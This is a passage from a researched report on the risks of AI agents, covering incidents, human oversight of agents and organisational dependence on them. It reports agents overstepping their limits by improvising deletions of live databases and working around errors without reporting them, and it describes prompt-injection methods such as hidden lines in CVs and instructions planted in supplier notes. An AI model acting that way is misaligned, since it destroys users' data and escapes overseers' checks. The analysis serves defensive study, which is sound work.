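An agent may also be wrong about what its action will affect. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the agent could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting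 it both make and carry out the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

### Could a person have made the same mistake?

Amazon argues that the Kiro incident could have happened with any developer tool, or with an engineer working by hand. Amazon is right about what made the damage possible, since the misconfigured role would have let an engineer delete the environment too. Likewise, any script could have used PocketOS's token, and Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly like one from ordinary deployment software. The argument also supports a sensible remedy, since a narrower role limits the damage whoever makes the mistake.

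But it is of little help in judging how likely the mistake was. A script deletes a live system only if somebody has written a deletion into it, perhaps by accident. An engineer would have to think of deletion as a solution and then go through with it. In Crane's account, nobody asked for a deletion, and the agent came up with it while trying to fix something else. The Financial Times describes Kiro's choice in much the same way. An unneeded permission can go unused for years when only people and scripts hold it, but an agent looking for a way past an obstacle may try it.

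Speed matters mostly because an agent chooses its own actions. Scripts are also fast, but somebody can read them before they run, and a person who improvises usually works slowly enough to have second thoughts or for a colleague to object. The deletion that PocketOS's agent improvised took nine seconds.

An excess permission also becomes riskier as the number of actions rises, even if the error rate stays the same. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Suppose that is true, and that people and agents both misuse an excess permission once in every 100,000 actions. An engineer who makes 50 changes a day would do so about once in eight years of work. A group of agents making 5,000 changes a day would do so about once every 20 days.

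Amazon has not published the error rates that would settle the question, and outsiders can struggle to establish even what part AI played in an incident. Nolan reports that after separate outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those outages involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had acted on bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. If the Financial Times is right that in the Kiro case the agent itself chose the deletion, AI's involvement there was more than a coincidence, even though a misconfigured role made the deletion possible.

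### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

None of these incidents involved an attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it and may act on it.

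Prompt injection can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the difference. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes these measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one.

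The applicant has no access to the recruitment system, but gets the software to use its own access. Security researchers call a program misused this way a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a paper about an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. Because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

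The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. Hardy argues that the fault was that it could not indicate which authority it was using for which file. Making the compiler refuse that one file name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two.

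Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging notes would give the compiler a capability for the file where the notes should go. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

The shop's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the shop's authority over payments, and it reads emails from customers, who have no such authority. If a customer's email leads the agent to refund somebody else's order, the customer has in effect used a payment key they never held. Under Hardy's solution, the surrounding program would supply a key that worked only for the order in question, so the email could not affect any other order. The email could still get the customer a refund they were not owed.

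That remaining problem is harder to fix in an agent than it was in the compiler. The compiler used different code for statistics and for debugging notes, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model doesn't separate the shop's policy from the customer's email in this way. The NCSC therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A narrow credential still limits the harm when the model is fooled, so The Record's report that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models seems too strong.

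The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, includes a confused deputy scenario. According to a summary by TechInformed, the agencies warn organisations that an agent with too many privileges can amplify a single compromise. For repetitive tasks, they suggest considering other solutions that may carry less risk than an agent.

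### Stolen tokens

An attacker who steals an agent's token can use the agent's access without having to fool the agent. Drift, from the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer and sales records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, investigators concluded that an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used them from 8 to 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers told The Hacker News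 (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims. The intruder spent several days exploring its Salesforce account, then copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. Larsen and colleagues judge that the campaign's main purpose was to find more credentials, because the intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys.

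No agent made a bad decision here, and the same theft could have happened to a supplier of ordinary software that stored its customers' tokens. Agents may make such thefts more damaging, because an agent is more useful when it can access more systems, and its supplier may then hold tokens for all of them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the intruder took Cloudflare's support cases.

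## Why people struggle to supervise agents

After the Kiro incident, Amazon required a second person to review changes to its live systems. A rule like this prevents damage only if the reviewer notices the problem before approving the change. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people who review agents' actions often miss problems, and that tiredness is only part of the reason.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

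The simplest way to supervise an agent is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. The person has to know what the action will do and whether it fits the task, usually while other work is waiting. The approval prompt also shows only one step in one system, and a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so the reviewer sees no reason in the request to refuse it.

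An approval prompt may not show what even a single step will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script named setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

A supervisor can instead approve a plan, which covers many actions with one decision. The supervisor has to know the goal, and understand each system well enough to judge whether the steps would achieve it. The agent hasn't acted yet, so the supervisor has time to think. But a plan can't include what the agent has yet to find out. A plan for the missing parcel would show a refund followed by a reorder, but not that the supplier's system was about to time out.

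Another option is to let the agent run, watch it and interrupt when something looks wrong. The supervisor then has to spot a mistake before it takes effect. PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Watching is harder still when the work spans several systems or the agent hands parts of it to subagents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee said "you can't really perceive" what subagents are doing. Even so, 69% of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they interrupt or redirect agents while the agents are working.

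Finally, a supervisor can audit the work afterwards, without time pressure but after the emails have gone out and the money has moved. The auditor needs records from every system and has to know what should have happened. If the parcel agent paid the customer twice, the payment service would list two valid refunds and the supplier one valid order. The auditor would have to compare both records with the original complaint to see the error. There may also be too much work to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Some developers cope by taking shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee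 that the code was correct.

### What a better prompt can do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when a prompt shows them more information. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests to judge, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
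| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers in both of those groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, so even a good summary did not reliably reveal harm that built up gradually. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most supervisors do, because reviewing was their only task and half of the requests were bad.

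### How many reviewers it takes

Better approval prompts take longer to read, so a company that gets many of them needs more people to review them. Suppose a company runs 40 agents and each asks for 30 approvals an hour, or 1,200 in total. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes ten hours of work every hour, which would require ten people doing nothing else.

| Requests reviewed | Number per hour | Time on each | People needed |
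|---|---|---|---|
| All, with a short description | 1,200 | 16 seconds | 5.3 |
| All | 1,200 | 30 seconds | 10 |
| All, with instructions and a full log | 1,200 | 39 seconds | 13 |
| One in ten | 120 | 30 seconds | 1 |
| 0.8% | about 10 | 30 seconds | 0.08 |
| 0.8% | about 10 | 5 minutes | 0.8 |

These figures are minimums because reviewers need breaks and requests arrive unevenly. A team with no spare time would fall behind in busy periods and leave agents waiting.

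In its February 2026 study, Anthropic judged 0.8% of tool calls irreversible. At that rate, one person could spend five minutes on each request and have time left over. The real share would probably be higher, because many agents carry out harmless actions without asking, so the requests that reach a reviewer are riskier on average. Some reversible actions, such as changing every price in a shop, also deserve a review. But even if one request in ten needed review, the company would need one reviewer instead of ten.

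Filtering actions for review helps only if the filter picks out the right ones. If it misses a dangerous action, nobody reviews it, and a filter that looks at one action at a time could easily pass the file addressed to the auditor. Supervisors may not even know a filter is operating. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that Claude, under a setting labelled "Needs approval", sometimes let an automated reviewer decide without notifying the user.

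Reviewing less could also make each review better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of the actions. This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, so it doesn't show how people behave. Under the same assumption, an attacker could tire the reviewer with dozens of routine requests before sending a harmful one.

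An experiment with people was less encouraging. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or block each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending or deleting. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 that got through. Most participants had chosen "ask" for most categories and then said yes when asked. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute Turan's model, but it suggests that fewer prompts alone won't produce more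 careful decisions.

### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many routine actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention, researchers need to include a request that people clearly should refuse.

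Anthropic's August 2026 announcement describes such a test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed.

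Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well at any point in a session.

Fatigue explains only a small part of these failures. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so rest breaks might have helped a little but could not have fixed the problem. Turan's simulation is far too optimistic because its reviewer starts out perfect. Part of the fall over a session may also reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked through fastest reached 50 prompts soonest.

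The human testers would have added little to the automated check, because it also caught most of the commands they refused. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to ordinary work. The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not their own, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and published the result to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the automated check as the default. The gap is large enough that these limits are unlikely to explain all of it, but an independent repetition on people's real projects would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic still recommends that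 people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt. The comparison is rough because the requests were different, but people whose job is to review may well pay more attention than people trying to get other work done. In the example with 40 agents, the ten reviewers would do nothing but review, and each would go past 50 prompts within 25 minutes.

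Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests, which it takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan describes the work in terms users understand and appears before they start clicking through prompts. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another approach, while most single requests give them little to disagree with. The rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but they could still miss a dangerous step in one.

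### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Some users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from a user's message until the agent stops.

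Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newcomers check each action in advance and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. The company acknowledges other explanations, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks, and notes that the product's default settings steered newcomers towards approving actions.

The rise in interruptions does not necessarily show that users are vigilant. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. They made another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because they already had enough help. The study also found that people were less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex,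 and the company considers both figures upper bounds.

Independent data support part of this account. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but objected to the agent's work after about 46%, usually with a correction or a report that something had failed. These users supervised actively, but mostly after the agent had acted, which suits unreleased code much better than refunds. The agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users therefore interrupted the agents more often than the agents stopped to ask, the opposite of what Anthropic had found with its own agent.

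### The irony of automation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Good supervision requires concentration, an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the work itself. Someone who reconciles invoices every week maintains all three by doing the job, while someone who approves an agent's reconciliations gets less practice and sees a stream of routine requests that are easy to answer quickly and out of habit.

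They add that training could make this worse, because developers may use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, and their supervisors will have even less reason to look closely.

The argument builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also take over when the system fails. An operator who only monitors loses skill through lack of practice, yet needs more skill than usual in an emergency. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

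Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor well. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to check those decisions is an "impossible task". *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had since become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

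The comparison with agents is good but imperfect. Bainbridge's operators had too little to look at, while an agent's supervisor may have too much. In both cases, the event that matters is rare. A person can also still judge many of an agent's decisions better than the agent can, so checking them is sometimes possible. But an agent that plans its own route has no equivalent of a plant's normal range of temperatures and pressures. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. Agents can also hide faults by working around an error instead of reporting it, as PocketOS's agent tried to do.

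The evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session. The claim that skills fade over months needs different evidence, which the next section covers. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. The training loop is a hypothesis, which they present as a potential risk.

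Improving supervision is partly up to the developers of agents and partly up to the organisations that use them. Developers could have supervisors record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, ask them what assumption their approval rests on, or group related actions into one review. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. They could also plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did.

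Most of these measures use up some of the time that agents save. If reviewers in the earlier example worked for half of each hour, the company would need 20 of them instead of ten. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system, and planted errors may have the same effect. Telling reviewers that some errors are tests might reduce that problem, though it could also lead them to dismiss a real error as a test.

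Bainbridge's proposals included alarms, regular practice at manual control, and automation that works at a pace and by methods the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. If a failure would develop too fast for a person to handle, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build a process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

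### Is supervision failing or changing form?

Anthropic has responded to such worries by arguing that people can oversee agents well without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents by giving instructions, approving plans and testing the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that approving actions one by one is becoming hard to sustain, and lists alternatives such as reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting agents partway through a task.

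The reply is persuasive about approval prompts. They stop only roughly one dangerous command in seven, and people who spend less time on them could supervise in better ways. Mitchell and colleagues accept some of this, since their remedies include grouped reviews and automated checks. They doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents act instead of returning results for a person to evaluate.

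The newer forms of oversight depend on people noticing errors in time. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to agents' work about equally often whether the agent had written nearly all the code or only part of it. Yet an automated scan found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if users correct the problems they notice and security flaws are hard to notice.

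Software is also an unusually favourable case for supervision, as Anthropic acknowledges, because code is easier to check than most other work. A shop owner who watches the parcel agent would probably notice a rude reply to a customer, but might not discover a duplicate refund until the end of the month.

Existing studies mostly count how often people interrupt or object, which provides little evidence about what they miss. Researchers could test this better by planting a harmful action in a running session, as Anthropic did with a prompt, and counting how many people stop it before it takes effect.

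## How organisations come to depend on agents

A company can usually correct an agent's mistake that a supervisor missed, as long as somebody still knows how to do the work by hand. That knowledge matters even more if the agent stops working. A company can lose this knowledge without noticing, because the agent keeps getting the work done.

### A test for dependence

A company can use agents heavily without depending on them. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on what people retain after using AI, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) ask whether a company's teams would perform as well as before if its AI assistant stopped for a week. A fuller test is to ask how long the work would take to resume if the agents stopped tomorrow, how good it would be, and who could do it.

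Two hypothetical online shops each get 60 complaints a day about missing parcels and leave nearly all of them to an agent. When the agent stops one morning, the first shop has two employees with their own logins and a written procedure, who already handle a few complaints by hand each week. At the second shop, the person who used to do this work left a year ago, and the refund policy exists only in the agent's instructions.

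| | Shop with trained staff | Shop without |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resume | About an hour | Several days, to recover logins and work out the policy |
| Quality | Much as before, but slower replies | Inconsistent refunds and missed reorders |
| Who could do it | Either of two employees | Nobody at first |

If each complaint takes a trained person 12 minutes, one employee can handle 40 in an eight-hour day, so two can keep up. Both shops use agents to the same extent, but only the second depends on them. It would also have trouble with complaints the agent had half finished. If the agent had paid a refund but not yet reordered the boots, somebody would need to know to check both systems before doing anything else.

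The answers also have to be judged against what the organisation can tolerate. A shop might survive three days of unanswered complaints, while a hospital pharmacy could not leave prescriptions that long.

### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine and concerns image-recognition software rather than agents. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a tool that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors then used it on some dates and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the tool in the three months after its introduction with examinations from the three months before.

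*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

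The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to the tool, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Zhou notes that it is unclear how the later patients came to be examined without AI, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this should have worked against a fall. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

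A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the tool and 36.3% after, but once adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after was no better than the rate before.

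Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the tool in some examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the effect is temporary, organisations might be able to restore the skill with a few weeks of practice.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it first appears. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool also didn't improve the doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result from a single study or a design open to other explanations. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial neither confirms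 nor refutes the finding.

### Programmers and office workers

Experiments with programmers mostly test whether people learn a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

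The group with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the group without it, and was not significantly faster. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs most when an agent's code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into errors and had to solve them.

Developers used the assistant in six different ways, with average quiz scores ranging from 24% to 86%. The highest scores came from developers who had the assistant write code and then made sure they understood it. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. They also took the quiz straight after the task, so it is weak evidence of how a year of work with agents would affect their skills.

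Longer studies of programmers give less direct evidence about skill loss. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, with 95 people answering both times. 82% reported spending less time writing code, and their work shifted towards directing and checking AI output. These engineers had less practice at writing code, but the survey did not test whether they had become worse at programming.

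*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions did not show this pattern. Perhaps stronger programmers use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. The study is observational, so it cannot rule out that the users who turned to AI were already improving more slowly.

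The most useful study of office work involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of them an AI drafting tool for three months. Independent raters scored the work without knowing who had used AI, under the design described in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. At the end, the lawyers also had to mark up a draft without the tool.

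According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), the lawyers who had been using AI did better on that last task than the others, by 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile. Three months of AI use had not eroded skills on average, but the advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers. Juniors had improved most while they had the tool, but showed no average gain without it.

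A firm that judged its junior staff by drafts they wrote with AI would overestimate what they could do in an outage. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles, where people scored higher with AI than they did afterwards without it.

Some short experiments find immediate harm and others don't. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost access to an assistant solved 76% of reading problems, compared with 89% for people who never had one. Those who lost access also skipped more questions, so part of the difference may be due to annoyance at losing the tool. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence of harm, and less educated participants did slightly better after using AI. Its follow-up questions were about the task participants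 had just completed, so they tested understanding of that task rather than general skill.

Together, the studies give more reason to worry about people who are still learning than about experienced staff. Riva and colleagues cite the term "never-skilling" for failing to learn a skill in the first place. This is harder to reverse than being out of practice, because the firm has to train its juniors from the beginning.

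### When staff leave

An organisation can lose an ability even if none of its employees gets worse at anything. If only one person can reconcile a shop's refunds with its bank account, the shop loses that ability when they leave. Conversely, a hundred people could forget how to do a task without much harm if two others stay in practice and can handle the volume.

Findings about individuals don't automatically apply to organisations. They apply best where each person works alone, as a doctor does during a colonoscopy, because an average decline in performance then affects patients directly. They apply less well to a team whose members can check and teach each other. Riva and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on organisations are mostly inferred from studies of individuals. They propose that teams will suffer more in outages if AI tools have replaced practice or documentation, but nobody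 has yet tested this.

The best evidence from a working organisation is mildly encouraging. The review describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which a company gave 5,172 customer-support workers an assistant, and they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. They kept part of that gain when the assistant went down, so they had apparently learned something from it. But these workers still handled every conversation themselves, and staff have far less to learn from an agent that answers customers on its own.

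Hiring fewer juniors could matter more in the long run than fading skills. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI now does the routine work that used to train them, and that the productivity gains may not outlast today's experts. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) uses an economic model in which people learn practical know-how in early-career jobs, and finds that competing firms automate more of those jobs than is good for society.

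A model can show how such a loss might happen, but not that it is happening. The Signal reports a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, based on payroll data analysed at Stanford. The gap is consistent with the argument, though other changes in the economy can also reduce junior hiring. If the argument is right, this route to dependence would be the slowest to reverse, because a firm that can't hire a specialist with ten years' experience has to wait ten years for someone to gain it.

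### Knowledge that only the agent has

An employee or agent that runs the missing-parcel task for a year learns things that no manual contains. For instance, the courier's system may mark parcels as delivered the evening before they arrive, or the supplier may reject orders for fewer than ten pairs. An employee would remember this and probably mention it to a colleague. An agent may save it as a note in its memory, or a developer may add it to the agent's prompt, without the staff ever hearing of it.

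There is little evidence on how often this happens. The Signal summarises a survey by the software company BambooHR of more than 1,600 salaried US workers, in which over a third said that knowledge now passes between people mainly through AI. These answers are self-reported impressions, and they don't show that the knowledge would be lost if the AI were removed.

An organisation can store knowledge in software without being worse off. The support company had trained its assistant on conversations from its best staff, and newer workers improved faster as a result. Riva and colleagues argue that, whether knowledge is held in people or in software, what matters is how far the organisation can access it, check it and pass it on.

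By that standard, a prompt in a file the shop controls is fairly safe. An agent's memory is less safe if it holds thousands of notes, some out of date. Logs record what the agent did but often not why, so somebody would have to work out the refund policy from hundreds of past refunds. The shop can reverse all of this while it still has access to the files and someone who can tell which notes are right. If the supplier holds the memory and the account closes, the shop may have to relearn everything from its mistakes.

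### More work than people could do

Suppose the first shop, with its two trained employees, grows and now gets 400 complaints a day. The agent handles them easily. The employees are as skilled as ever, but together they can handle only 80 a day, so a three-day outage would leave 960 customers waiting. The shop would need ten people to keep up without the agent. It has become dependent on the agent through growth alone, which a test of the employees' skills would not reveal.

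Agents differ most from assistants in how much output an organisation loses without them. If an assistant makes support staff 15% more productive, losing it cuts their output by about 13%, which a company could cover for a while with overtime. Losing an agent that does the whole task removes nearly all the output.

In software development, the amount of code can quickly outgrow what people can manage on their own. A developer who now produces at least 10,000 lines a week with agents would struggle without them to keep up that pace or to maintain the existing code.

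A company can reverse this dependence by hiring, if it can afford to and trained people are available, or by taking on less work. In an outage, the shop could deal with the most expensive parcels first and apologise to the other customers. That may be acceptable for a few days, so high volume makes a company dependent only if the work can't wait.

### Relying on one supplier's model

An organisation may also come to rely on a particular model. The organisation's developers adjust prompts until that model behaves well, build checks around its usual mistakes, and learn which tasks not to give it. Another model may perform better on average but still fail on customer complaints that the old one handled. Switching therefore means testing the whole workflow again, which takes days for a shop with one agent and could take months for a bank with hundreds.

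Organisations most often lose access to a model through an outage, which is usually also the shortest kind of interruption. On 10 June 2025, problems at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the company's API for more than ten hours. A shop with trained staff could get through a day like that by hand, while one without them could do little but wait, though it would probably lose only a day's work.

A supplier can also withdraw a model permanently. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after many of them complained. Developers who used GPT-4o through the API kept their access throughout. Business customers normally get notice of a retirement, but they can't refuse it. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids this problem but has to maintain the model itself.

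A government can also make a supplier unavailable. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its purchases, and can also apply to contractors' work for the Pentagon. A contractor with agents built on Claude might then have to rebuild them on another model for that work, even though Claude was running normally.

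The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

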